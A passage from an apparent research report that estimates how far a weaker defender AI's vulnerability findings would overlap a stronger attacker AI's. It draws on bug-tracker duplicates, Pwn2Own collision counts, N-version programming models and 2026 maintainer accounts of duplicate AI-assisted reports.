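That explanation may be right, but only if makers fix the easier flaws sooner. A flaw with a duplicate stays in the calculation until the maker fixes it. If each flaw stayed equally hard to find, and difficulty were unrelated to patching speed, the mix of easy and hard flaws still open would not change and the chance of rediscovery would not fall. It is plausible that makers fix easier flaws sooner, since a second report may prompt a maker to hurry, and Google was fastest with critical flaws, which people also rediscovered most. If they don't, the chance of finding a given flaw must drop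 after the first report, which would point towards shared cues.

The researchers looked for one possible cause, higher pay for stable releases, and found no evidence of it in either programme. Higher pay might have led hunters to hold back a flaw from a development release until it reached the stable one, when several of them would report it at about the same time. The researchers also suggest, but did not test, that people may be most likely to find a flaw shortly after programmers introduce it. This would make sense if each new release prompts many people to examine the same new code.

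### Heartbleed and shared cues

These explanations are hard to separate even in a well-known case. Heartbleed had been in OpenSSL for about two years when Mehta and Codenomicon found it within a few days of each other. If each had been equally likely to find it at any time in those two years, the chance of them finding it within a week of each other would have been about 1.9%.

Ease of discovery doesn't explain this very well, because nobody had reported the flaw for about two years, even though OpenSSL supported as much as two thirds of web traffic. Few people may have looked, since the project had very little money. A shared cue would fit the timing better, but Herr and colleagues don't identify one.

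The 1.9% figure also makes the case look more surprising than it is, because trackers record only the pairs of finds that happened close together. If Codenomicon had reached the same code two months later, after the fix, nobody would know that it could have found the flaw, and Heartbleed would not be a famous example of rediscovery. Heartbleed is therefore evidence that near-simultaneous discovery happens, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

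Herr and colleagues doubt that most rediscovery is simultaneous. They see Android's average lag of just under a month and a half between discoveries as a sign of more independent work. Chrome's duplicates may come sooner because its bug tracker is more open. Stagefright is the best example in their data of a cue that prompts rediscovery. The patch for the original flaw left many related ones in place, and several of these had more than one finder, including one that had three.

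What the early peak implies for two AIs depends on its cause. If rediscoveries peak early because some vulnerabilities are easy to find, the weaker AI should find the easy part of the attacker's list whenever it searches. If they peak early because finders respond to shared cues, the defender needs to react to the same cues as the attacker, for instance by searching each new release on the day it comes out. If the peak appears mostly because trackers stop counting rediscoveries once a record is closed, overlap would keep growing long after that.

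### Contests between expert teams

Contests avoid some of these problems, because several expert teams prepare attacks on the same products for the same date. At Pwn2Own, which TrendAI's Zero Day Initiative organises, teams have to demonstrate their attacks on stage. *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026 Day 3*, by the contest's co-host VicOne, defines a collision as an attempt involving a vulnerability that another researcher had discovered or that was previously known, even if the attempt also uses new flaws.

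Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*, posted the result of each attempt at the January contest, which covered car systems and chargers for electric cars. Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, did the same for the May contest, whose targets were business software, browsers and AI tools. Counting the entries gives:

| Contest | Working attempts | Collisions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
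| Automotive, day one | 24 | 8 | 33% |
| Automotive, day two | 27 | 14 | 52% |
| Automotive, day three | 13 | 7 | 54% |
| **Automotive, total** | **64** | **29** | **45%** |
| Berlin, day one | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| Berlin, day two | 12 | 4 | 33% |
| Berlin, day three | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| **Berlin, total** | **36** | **10** | **28%** |

The denominator leaves out failed attempts and withdrawals. Including these, the posts list 49 attempts in Berlin and 72 at the automotive contest, though VicOne counts 73 at the latter. The posts list one automotive attempt as a plain success even though its flaw was already public, so 29 may be slightly too low.

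These shares are much higher than the duplicate rates from bug trackers, but they are again figures for a whole group rather than for a pair. The share rises from day to day, probably because later teams have more earlier attempts to collide with. If any two attempts on the same product have a chance p of sharing a flaw, an attempt that follows k others collides with at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Fitting this formula to the automotive results product by product gives a p of about 17%, far below the headline 45%.

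Even 17% may be too high an estimate of the overlap between two rival teams, because some collisions involve flaws that were known before the contest. Childs describes only three of Berlin's ten collisions as collisions with an earlier attempt. In two others, the vendor already knew of the flaw. For the remaining five, he says only that the flaw was already known or disclosed.

Collision rates differ greatly between products. Childs and his colleagues saw ten working attempts on the Grizzl-E, a car charger, and eight were collisions, which corresponds to a p of about 50%. None of the four working attempts on a Sony car system were collisions. For Berlin, Childs lists five working attempts on Windows 11 without a collision and three on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, all of them collisions. These numbers are small, so the Windows result doesn't prove that Windows has an enormous supply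 of flaws. If five teams each picked one flaw at random from a pool of only ten, all five would pick different ones 30% of the time.

Grouping the Berlin products gives somewhat better evidence. Long-established software (Windows, Red Hat Linux, Edge, Exchange, SharePoint and VMware's ESXi) had one collision in 13 working attempts, compared with nine in 23 for AI-related products, most of which are young. A gap at least this wide in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in twenty, and the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests because the groups were chosen after seeing the results. But the gap agrees with the browser data, where rediscovery also seems easier in newer code.

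Contest results can understate or overstate how often teams find the same flaws. A team shows one working attack per attempt and may withhold other flaws it knows of, so two teams can share more findings than the results show. Teams may also favour the flaws that are quickest to find, which their rivals are most likely to have found too. But Childs reports that on the second day of the automotive contest, new flaws in an Alpine car system earned $5,000 and a flaw from an earlier attempt earned $2,500, so teams had a reason to avoid obvious flaws. Some teams may also have used AI tools, so these rates may not be purely human.

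One recent result comes closer to measuring coverage. The Hungarian news article *Rájárt a rúd a Samsung Galaxy S26-ra* (Origo, 2026) reports that three teams at Pwn2Own Ireland in October 2026 broke into Samsung's Galaxy S26 phone, each with a combination of four flaws. Samsung apparently already knew about three of the first team's flaws, three of the second's and one of the third's, or seven of twelve (58%). However, the teams may have used some of the same flaws, and Samsung may have learned of them from other people's reports. Each attack included at least one flaw Samsung knew about, so faster fixes might have stopped all three.

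### Why one average is not enough

An attacker's older stock of flaws will consist mostly of ones that are hard to find, because other people soon find the easy ones and vendors fix them. This may partly explain why outsiders found only 5.76% of BUSBY's private stock in a year, a smaller share than the trackers record within a few months.

If an attacker has 100 flaws, 20 easy and 80 hard, and a defender finds 60% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones, the defender finds 12 + 4 = 16 flaws, or 16%. Once makers fix those, the attacker has 8 easy flaws and 76 hard ones. A second, equally capable defender searching independently would find about 8.6 of the remaining 84, or 10%, because a smaller share of them are easy. Using 16% for both searches would overestimate the second, and the error would grow with each round of fixes. A coverage estimate therefore needs separate rates for easy and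 hard flaws, each with a stated search time.

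## From equal human researchers to a weaker and a stronger AI

Bug trackers and contests show how often people find the same flaws, but not how skilled each person was or how much code each one read. Both factors matter when the searchers are two AIs of unequal ability, and a model from the study of software failures includes both. In that model, overlap is usually lower when the searchers differ in ability, but it can be several times higher when they read all of the code instead of part of it.

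### A probability for each flaw

Suppose some software contains a fixed set of vulnerabilities. For each one, let a be the attacker's detection probability, meaning the chance that the attacker finds it with the effort it actually spends, and let d be the defender's. Assume also that the two search separately, so that for any particular flaw, one side's success has no effect on the other's. The chance that both find that flaw is then a × d. Adding up these products over all the flaws gives the expected number of shared finds, and their average splits into two parts:

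average of (a × d) = (average of a) × (average of d) + covariance of a and d.

The covariance is positive if the flaws that are easier than average for the attacker also tend to be easier than average for the defender. It is negative if each side tends to find what the other misses. Dividing by the average of a gives coverage:

coverage = average of d + (covariance ÷ average of a).

Strictly, this is the ratio of two expected numbers, which is close to the expected coverage when the counts are large.

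If every flaw were equally easy to find, the covariance would be zero, and a defender that finds 36% of all flaws would also find 36% of the attacker's. In practice, some flaws are easier to find than others. A flaw that the attacker found is more likely to be an easy one, so the defender is more likely to have found it too. The findings of two searchers who never communicate can therefore overlap far more than their average success rates would imply.

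The assumption that the two sides search separately fails when something sends both to the same code at the same time, as the Stagefright announcement did with Android researchers. The model can, however, represent the effects of similar training as a larger covariance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that programmers with the same training or reference materials tend to make the same misinterpretations.

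### Programs that fail together

The mathematics comes from research on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs, which *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested.

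Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million random inputs. A version failed a test if its results differed from those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

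The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently at their observed rates, about 126 inputs would have caused joint failures, a tenth of the actual number. About half of the faults involved two or more versions. For example, more than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees at the chosen point.

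Having the same teacher doesn't seem to explain this, because in a preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared in versions from both universities. Knight and Leveson warn that their result comes from a single small problem and may not extend to others. Some proponents of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In a review, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report that later experiments gave similar results. They add that combining versions still helped, as systems that took a majority vote among three of the 27 programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs.

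Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already provided an explanation. For each input, they considered the proportion of a population of programmers whose program would fail on it. If two programs come from random members of this population, the chance that both fail on a random input is

(average proportion)² + variance of the proportion.

A variance can't be negative, and this one is zero only if essentially every input is equally hard. Programs written independently will therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In an invented example from the 2001 review, a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs, but once one program has failed on an input, a second has a 64% chance of failing on it too.

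Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. What is hard for one team may then be easy for another, so a covariance, which can be negative, replaces the variance. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same equations to two procedures that look for faults in a single program, which is almost exactly what an attacker and a defender do when they search the same code. They worked with the chance of missing a fault, but the covariance is the same for joint misses as for joint finds.

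### A worked example

A hypothetical piece of software has 40 easy flaws, 40 medium ones and 20 hard ones. The attacker is better than the defender at finding all three kinds, especially the hard ones.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of flaws | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Attacker's detection probability | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.74 (average) |
| Defender's detection probability | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.362 (average) |
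| Attacker's expected finds | 38 | 28 | 8 | 74 |
| Defender's expected finds | 28 | 8 | 0.2 | 36.2 |
| Expected shared finds | 26.6 | 5.6 | 0.08 | 32.3 |
| Coverage | 70% | 20% | 1% | 44% |

The defender finds 36.2% of all the flaws, and the covariance adds 7.4 percentage points, which gives an average coverage of 43.6%. Coverage varies widely around this average. In ten searches of the whole code, the defender would on average find fewer than one of the eight hard flaws that the attacker is expected to find.

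If the attacker were replaced by a second searcher at the defender's level, the two would share 21.2 of the 36.2 flaws each finds, an overlap of 59%. The defender covers more of this peer's list than of the attacker's because easy flaws make up 77% of the peer's finds and only 51% of the attacker's. Two searchers at the attacker's level would overlap by 80%. The overlap between equals, at either level, would therefore overestimate how much of the attacker's list the defender finds.

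Whether peer overlap overstates coverage depends more on how the attacker's advantage varies with difficulty than on its size. If the attacker were 1.3 times as likely as the defender to find each flaw, easy or hard, its list would have the same mix of easy and hard flaws as a peer's, and coverage would be exactly 59%, the same as for a peer. Peer overlap overstates coverage only when the attacker's relative advantage grows with difficulty. That seems more likely, because a weak searcher already finds many of the easy flaws, which leaves little room for improvement on them. The human data can't confirm this assumption, because no study measured the same flaws against both a weaker and a stronger group. Severity can't be used as a measure of difficulty, since people rediscovered both critical and low-severity Chromium flaws more often than moderate ones.

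### How much each side reads

Each peer in the example searches all of the code, which few human researchers could do with a program as large as a browser. Suppose instead that each peer reads a separately chosen random tenth of the code and is as good as before at spotting flaws in that part. Every detection probability falls to a tenth of its former value. Each peer then expects to find 3.62 flaws, and expects the other to find 0.21 of those as well. The overlap drops from 59% to 5.9%, even though neither peer's skill has changed.

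The same applies to unequal searchers. What counts is how much of the code that the attacker searched the defender also searched.

| What the two sides read | Overlap between two peers | Coverage of the attacker by the defender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both read everything | 59% | 44% |
| Both read the same tenth | 59% | 44% |
| The other side reads a tenth, the defender reads everything | 59% | 44% |
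| The other side reads everything, the defender reads a random tenth | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Each reads its own random tenth | 5.9% | 4.4% |

A low human rate may thus reflect how little code each person reads more than how hard the flaws are to find. An AI whose owner pays for it to read a whole codebase could overlap with another AI far more than two people do, even if it were no better than they are at judging a given page of code. In the example, the overlap rises from 5.9% for two people who each read a tenth of the code to 44% for two unequal AIs that read all of it. Reading all the code multiplies the overlap by ten, while the difference in skill lowers it by about a quarter.

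The 5.9% is close to the 5.76% of BUSBY's stock that outsiders found in a year according to Ablon and Bogart, but this is a coincidence and doesn't support the model. The detection probabilities and the tenth are invented, and if each peer read a twentieth, the result would be 2.9%. Ablon and Bogart's figure also covers all outsiders, not one searcher.

Overlap figures alone can't show how much of a low rate is due to effort. Two peers who each read only a tenth of the code might overlap by 5.9%, and they could increase that tenfold by reading the rest. Two peers who read everything would also overlap by 5.9% if each had a 5.9% chance of finding any given flaw and all flaws were equally hard to find, but they couldn't increase it by reading more. Researchers would need to know which code each person had examined to tell these cases apart, and trackers don't record this.

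Bounties and shared cues draw human researchers to the same components, which raises the overlap in their findings. The gain from reading all the code would therefore probably be smaller than tenfold, but how much smaller is unknown.

### Searching the same code again

An AI's owner can also run it on the same code several times. If each run had an independent chance of finding each flaw, two runs by the defender would find 51 of the 100 flaws. A calculation that gave every flaw the average probability of 36.2% would predict 59. That prediction is too high because the second run, like the second defender in the earlier example, would have mostly hard flaws left to find. Littlewood and colleagues prove that such a calculation overestimates the number found whenever difficulty varies.

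On the same assumption of independent chances, further runs would change coverage as follows:

| Runs by the defender | Coverage of easy flaws | Medium | Hard | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 1% | 44% |
| 2 | 91% | 36% | 2% | 61% |
| 10 | 100% | 89% | 10% | 86% |

These gains are probably too large. Like a duplicate rate, the 20% for medium flaws could also mean that the AI always recognises the same eight of the 40 and never the other 32, in which case extra runs add nothing. One run can't rule this out, but comparing two runs can, because they would share all eight medium finds in this case and only 1.6 on average if the chances were independent. A real AI probably falls somewhere in between, and only tests on real models can show where.

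If repeating the same kind of search does stop turning up new faults, a different kind of searcher may find more. Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on railway signalling software. Psychologists trained half of a group of 88 computer science students to check code by reading it and half to test it by running it, and planted eight faults in each of two simulated programs. The final analysis included only 27 checkers and 36 testers. On average, two checkers would miss 24% of the faults and two testers 31%, but a checker and a tester together would miss only 19%, even though testers were the weaker group.

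### Ways of being stronger

"Stronger" can mean several things, and they have different consequences for coverage.

In the simplest case, the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one finds and more. Coverage then reaches the ceiling described earlier, which in the example is 36.2 ÷ 74, or 49%, and can be calculated from the two counts alone. This case might roughly describe two versions of the same model if the newer one searched thoroughly. But a higher detection probability on every flaw doesn't guarantee that the stronger AI will find everything the weaker one does. The attacker in the example is better at all three kinds and still misses about four of the defender's 36 finds, mostly by chance on easy and medium flaws.

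The two AIs may instead have different strengths. The railway experiment shows how this lowers coverage, and it is unusually informative because the number of faults was known and dozens of people looked for each one. Among checkers, who looked for faults by reading, 85% found one fault that only 6% of testers found, and 19% found another that 72% of testers found. Based on the miss rates for all 16 faults, a second checker would find about 68% of what the first finds, while a tester would find about 49%. Testers found 52% of the faults overall, so they were slightly less likely than usual to find a fault that a checker had found.

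Even in this small experiment, coverage depended on the program. By the same calculation, a tester would cover 54% of a checker's finds in the first program and 44% in the second, although the testers' average success was almost the same in both. Coverage measured on one piece of software may therefore poorly predict coverage on another, even with the same two searchers. The participants were students looking for planted signalling faults, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to vulnerabilities.

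The worst case for a defender is that the stronger AI finds a whole class of flaws that the weaker one never finds. Suppose the defender's chance of finding each hard flaw is zero instead of 1%. Overall coverage falls only from 43.6% to 43.5%, and a single test would probably not reveal the difference, because a defender with a 1% chance on each of 20 hard flaws finds none of them 82% of the time. But the difference matters to someone deciding whether to buy more computing. At 1%, 100 independent runs would find about 63% of the hard flaws, whereas at zero, extra runs would never find any, and overall coverage could never exceed 66 ÷ 74, or 89%.

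Overall coverage also depends on how large the new class is. If the attacker could find another 100 flaws of a kind that the defender always misses, coverage would fall from 44% to 19%, even though the defender would be no worse at finding other flaws. A test on known flaws would not show this drop if none of them were of the new kind.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

Overlap has another use, which is to estimate how many flaws nobody has found yet. Ecologists do this with animals. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, explains the method with frogs. One catches some frogs in a pond, marks and releases them, and later catches a second batch. If many of the second batch have marks, the first catch must have included a large part of the population. The estimate is

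total = (first count × second count) ÷ number caught both times.

For software, two teams search the same code, and the flaws both find take the place of the marked frogs. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version in which a security team reviews the code and leaves the flaws it finds unfixed, to see whether the quality-assurance team also finds them.

With the expected counts from the example, the method gives 74 × 36.2 ÷ 32.3, or about 83 flaws, when there are 100. This 17% error in the total leads to a much larger error in the number of flaws left to find. The attacker and the defender together find about 78, so the estimate implies that five remain, while the true number is 22, more than half of them hard. Geer's adjusted formula also gives 83, because the counts here are not small enough for the adjustment to matter. The estimate is too low because the method assumes, as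 Geer notes, that every frog is equally likely to be caught. Here both searchers tend to find the easy flaws, which raises the overlap and lowers the estimated total.

The estimate's error depends on who searches. Two peers at the defender's level would estimate 62 flaws, even if each read only a random tenth of the code, because the smaller counts and the smaller overlap cancel out. The railway experiment had 16 planted faults, eight in each program. The average results for two checkers would give an estimate of about 13. A checker and a tester would give about 17, slightly too many, because they tended to find different faults.

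This method could badly mislead a defender who ran its own AI twice. The second run would repeat 59% of the first run's finds, so the defender would estimate that there are 62 flaws in total and that a single run finds 59% of them. In fact, a single run finds 36% of all flaws and 44% of those the attacker finds.

Some versions of the method drop the assumption of equal chances. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) lists models in which detection probability varies between bugs, and one in which it also varies between testers. These models need more than two searches, because two searches produce only three counts (the bugs each side found alone and the bugs both found), and the simple formula already uses all three to estimate the total and the two success rates.

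*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects the method for fuzzing results altogether, partly because the finds are not statistically independent and partly because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability. If an analyst mistakes one flaw for two, the overlap shrinks and the estimated total rises, which can offset or even reverse the bias from easy flaws. Even if the analyst matches crashes to flaws correctly, comparing searches reveals nothing about a class of flaw that none of the searchers can find.

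## Duplicate reports from people using AI tools

Two AIs that each read a whole codebase should overlap more in the flaws they find than two people who each read a small part of it, but that prediction came from invented numbers. In 2026, many people began running AI models over open-source projects, and maintainers complained that different reporters kept sending them the same flaws. These complaints show that AI-assisted searchers overlap, but few maintainers counted how often. The reports also came from a crowd of people, so they don't measure the overlap between a weaker and a stronger AI.

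### What maintainers saw

Much of the discussion took place in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a thread on oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software. Jeremy Stanley, who helps lead vulnerability handling for the cloud software OpenStack, started it on 28 April by asking whether embargoes still made sense when so many people reporting flaws used large language models (LLMs). The next day Clemens Lang (2026) of Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, wrote that his team was getting duplicate reports from "multiple independent groups that use LLMs, within the embargo period". Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, added on 30 April that the kernel's duplicates arrived within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

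Neither of them gave a number, but on 21 May Douglas Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, wrote of "maybe a third of valid security bugs being reported more than once". This is the closest thing in the thread to a duplicate rate, and it is 2.6 times the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found among human reporters. However, it is only an impression, and Bagnall didn't give a count or say what period it covered. He also wrote that the invalid reports had so far all been invalid in different ways. If so, a second report of the same flaw is some evidence that the flaw is real.

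Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, made the best-known complaint on 17 May. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* quotes him on the "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools". In a longer extract on GamingOnLinux (2026), he mentions reports of flaws that developers had fixed a week or a month earlier. The older human data contain few such late reports, so duplicate counts that include them will be higher for that reason alone.

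Willy Tarreau, a long-time kernel maintainer, said in March that the Linux kernel's security list was getting five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. On 8 May, in *Documentation*, a discussion of the kernel's reporting rules, Tarreau (2026) wrote that there had been about one duplicate a day over the previous week. If the list received as many reports in May as in March, a rough estimate is that at most 11% to 25% of distinct bugs were reported more than once.

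That estimate is not far from the human rates, which ranged from 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android. Duplicates may therefore be little more common per flaw than they used to be, even though the number feels enormous to maintainers. The number of reports had grown 12- to 35-fold, so duplicates would have grown as much even at an unchanged rate. The estimate is too high if the volume kept rising after March, but it also includes many reports that did not describe a real security flaw, and excluding those would raise it.

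The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, have published more figures than most. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote on 22 April that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities. He also noted "very detailed duplicates", which he took as a sign that the reporters had used AI. Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quotes Stenberg as saying that by late May curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In his slides of 6 October, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg charts curl's figures for September 2026, including the hours between reports and the share that were real vulnerabilities. He does not chart duplicates, and explains them only by saying that more than one person runs the same tools.

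On 5 November, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sent the curl project 45 claimed vulnerabilities from a new scanning service. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and accepted another 36 as ordinary bugs. He expects that somebody else would have found them if Anthropic had not. But these 41 problems apparently remained even though curl had received hundreds of AI-assisted reports in the preceding months.

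### Anthropic's own duplicates

Anthropic's disclosure records are larger than any of these, but they do not settle the question either. Its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) lists 5,087 vulnerabilities that the company had reported to 680 open-source projects by 2 November 2026. Some of the totals had fallen since October, and *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that many reported findings had turned out to duplicate the company's other findings. The cleaning rules of Herr and colleagues would not count these as rediscoveries, because both reports come from one party. Still, these duplicates show that it is hard to match reports of the same flaw. If a company can miss a match between two of its own reports, a maintainer comparing reports from two strangers probably will too, and some real duplicates will go uncounted.

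A count of the findings that someone outside Anthropic had already reported would be more useful, because it would show how much of a strong model's list other searchers also have. Anthropic includes these findings in its total of valid findings but doesn't give a separate number. It marks them as duplicates on the cards it publishes for individual findings, so outsiders may be able to count them once it has published enough cards. But that count would combine all other searchers.

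### Should maintainers treat AI-found flaws as public?

In his opening post, Stanley wrote that he was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw a reporter had found with an LLM, and to stop embargoing such flaws. Jacob Bachmeyer (2026) made the fullest case for this in the thread. A second person with a similar tool may send the maintainers a duplicate report or, if that person is a criminal, may start attacks during the embargo. Secrecy also slows down the fix, so Bachmeyer would refuse an embargo for any flaw found with a public LLM.

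The kernel developers adopted much of this argument. Under the older rules in the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, people reported flaws privately unless they had good reason to think a flaw was already public or trivial to discover, for example because anyone could find it again with a widely available scanner. On 6 May, Torvalds proposed treating all bugs found with AI as public. Tarreau then drafted a rule to that effect, which is now in the documentation. He explained that several researchers find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". Reporters still must not publish any code that triggers the bug.

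Other projects moved in the same direction. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle said the maintainers of BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, three programs that look up internet addresses, seemed to agree. On 26 October, curl began handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public, but Stenberg attributes this entirely to the workload, so a policy change is not always evidence of overlap.

Greg Dahlman objected that it matters how the reporter found the flaw. Almost anybody can repeat a search done with a small free model on a desktop computer, but not one for which Anthropic spent tens of thousands of dollars on computing. He also argued that ending embargoes would not reduce the work, because AI had lowered the cost of finding flaws more than the cost of fixing them. Stanley passed on a colleague's similar argument that public LLMs are slow and expensive, so saying that anyone could find a flaw with one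 amounts to saying that anyone could find any flaw with enough time and money.

Tarreau took the opposite view of small models. In his opinion, a determined researcher could run a small model several times and help it dig further, and larger models only find flaws faster. If he is right, a weaker defender could make up for much of its disadvantage by searching longer. His evidence is one case, in which he asked a model on his own computer to look for a certain class of bug in all of the kernel's networking code, and it found one that the developers had recently published. He gave it no hint about that bug, but he chose the class, and he doesn't mention how many other published bugs the model missed. One success shows that a small model can find some of the same flaws, but not what share of them it would find.

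Dahlman and Tarreau disagree about whether a small model can find the difficult flaws at all, and duplicate reports can't resolve that. In the message that Tarreau quotes, Torvalds called a bug "not secret" if somebody had found it with more or less standard AI tools, and he explicitly excluded special hardware and efforts on the scale of a nation state. His claim therefore wouldn't cover an attacker with a much stronger private model.

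ROI AI (2026), apparently a vendor of AI security tools, did not accept that duplicates were common. It had reported about a dozen issues to OpenStack, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. If a third of OpenStack's flaws had a second report, as Bagnall estimates for Samba, about a quarter of all reports would be duplicates, and a dozen reports would contain no duplicates only about 3% of the time. But OpenStack may have fewer duplicates than Samba, and overloaded maintainers may not tell reporters that someone else had already reported the flaw.

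Stanley and Kroah-Hartman suspected that AI companies train their models on users' prompts and the models' answers, which could pass one user's discovery to another. Dahlman thought this too slow to be the main worry, because embargoes on the relevant lists last at most 14 days. One of Stanley's colleagues estimated that new data takes about six months to reach a public model. Retraining is therefore very unlikely to explain duplicates that arrive on the same day. Shared cues, or similar models reading the same code, are more likely causes.

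### From duplicates to coverage

Someone deciding on an embargo needs to know the chance that anybody else will find the flaw, including people who would never report it. A figure for a whole crowd suits that purpose, and it correctly starts from the flaws that defenders have already found. Coverage starts from the flaws that the attacker has found, so it can be low even if the attacker knows nearly every flaw that people find with public models.

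The second difficulty is that many reporters probably use the same few models, which is how Torvalds and Stenberg both explain the duplicates. To the extent that they do, the duplicates measure how often a model finds the same flaws again. That rate overstates how many of a stronger attacker's findings a weaker defender would share, if the attacker's advantage is greatest on the hard flaws. Duplicates from different models would be better evidence, but Stenberg notes that reporters rarely mention which model they used. Unless maintainers start asking, nobody can tell which duplicates came from different models, which is one reason to prefer controlled comparisons between named models.

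The number of reporters has also grown, by an unknown amount. Suppose 50 equal searchers produced the human rate of 12.7%. The earlier crowd formula then gives a rate of 33% for 150 searchers and 74% for 500, even though any two searchers overlap no more than before. Tripling the number of searchers would be enough to produce Samba's rate of one third. The real increase would be smaller, because flaws differ in difficulty. AI probably also made each searcher more productive, but we can't tell from the duplicate rate alone how much of the rise came from that.

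Before the current AI tools, an influx of bounty hunters during the COVID-19 pandemic led to a disproportionate increase in duplicate valid reports, according to research cited in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026). The paper also describes the effect of AI-generated reports on bounty platforms. Bugcrowd's queue grew by 334% in three weeks, and various programmes now demand working demonstrations, charge deposits or limit how many reports a newcomer can send. Rules like these keep out some duplicates, so future duplicate rates may fall without any change in what searchers find.

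Handling reports publicly will probably also reduce duplicates. Reporters to the kernel's private list couldn't see what others had already sent, so they had no way to avoid duplicates, but they can check a public tracker before reporting. A drop in duplicates after a project opens its tracker is therefore little evidence about whether two searchers would find the same flaws. Pausing reports can raise the duplicate rate. curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, and Stenberg expected an unusually high risk of duplicates when it reopened, because finders might have saved up their reports.

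Much of what people report twice is easy to find. Bachmeyer suggested that duplicates may indicate "low-hanging fruit". The strongest counterexample to general overlap also comes from curl. On 15 September an Anthropic researcher using the company's scanning service reported one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time. By then the project had received at least one AI-assisted report a day for months, apart from the July break. Unless the flaw was very new, many people with public tools had searched the same code and either missed it or found it and kept quiet. This is only one flaw, but an attacker would want flaws like it much more than the minor ones common in duplicate reports.

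### Dirty Frag and Copy Fail 2

Even when two reports of serious flaws match, the second may not be an independent rediscovery. In a case iTnews describes from May 2026, Hyunwoo Kim had privately reported Dirty Frag, which lets an ordinary user of a Linux system take full control of it, under an embargo until 12 May. On 7 May, a developer known as Trevor accidentally broke the embargo by disclosing a flaw called Copy Fail 2. Trevor had not known about the embargo, had found the flaw by reading a public change to the kernel's code, and said that no AI was involved.

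The vulnerable code behind Copy Fail 2 dated from January 2017, and two people found the flaw nine years later at about the same time. The code change that Trevor read was probably a fix prompted by Kim's report, so the second discovery probably depended on the first. Kim's own search may also have been prompted by Copy Fail, a flaw in the same family as Dirty Frag that had become public at the end of April. A researcher who had only the dates would probably conclude, wrongly, that both people had used similar models, since AI reports were flooding the kernel's security list that month.

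The case would be hard to count even if the two had worked independently, because Dirty Frag combines two flaws and Copy Fail 2 seems to be only one of them. The temporary workaround for Copy Fail 2 disables two parts of the kernel, while the one for Dirty Frag disables those two and a third. A tracker might record the pair as a duplicate, a partial match or two separate vulnerabilities.

Nobody knows how many of the other duplicates from 2026 began with a public code change. Stenberg has noticed that whenever curl announces new vulnerabilities, an "army of AI-using researchers" immediately looks for similar mistakes and for gaps in the fixes. Bagnall points out that LLMs make it easier to work backwards from a patch to an attack. But Tarreau says models no longer need a patch to start from, and his own experiment provides a little evidence for this.

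An attacker who keeps a flaw secret gives the defender no cue about where to look, such as a report, a fix in the public code or an announcement. Overlap that depends on these cues will therefore be missing for the flaws that the defender most needs to find. Only the overlap that remains without cues is relevant to the attacker's private stock of flaws, and the maintainers' accounts don't separate it from the rest.

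### Flaws that attackers used

VulnCheck, a company that tracks which vulnerabilities attackers exploit, identified 1,061 vulnerabilities from the first half of 2026 that people had found with AI assistance, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026). Attackers are known to have exploited 14 of them (1.3%), about the same share as for all vulnerabilities disclosed in that period.

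VulnCheck counted only the flaws that attackers were known to have used, so the 1.3% doesn't measure how much the findings of AI-assisted defenders and attackers overlap. An attacker may hold a flaw without using it, or use it without anybody noticing. If a defender finds an attacker's flaw and the maker patches it in time, the attacker may never use it. In VulnCheck's data, that success would look the same as a flaw no attacker ever knew about. Some of the 14 exploited flaws may not count as overlap either, because attackers may have learned of them from the public announcement.

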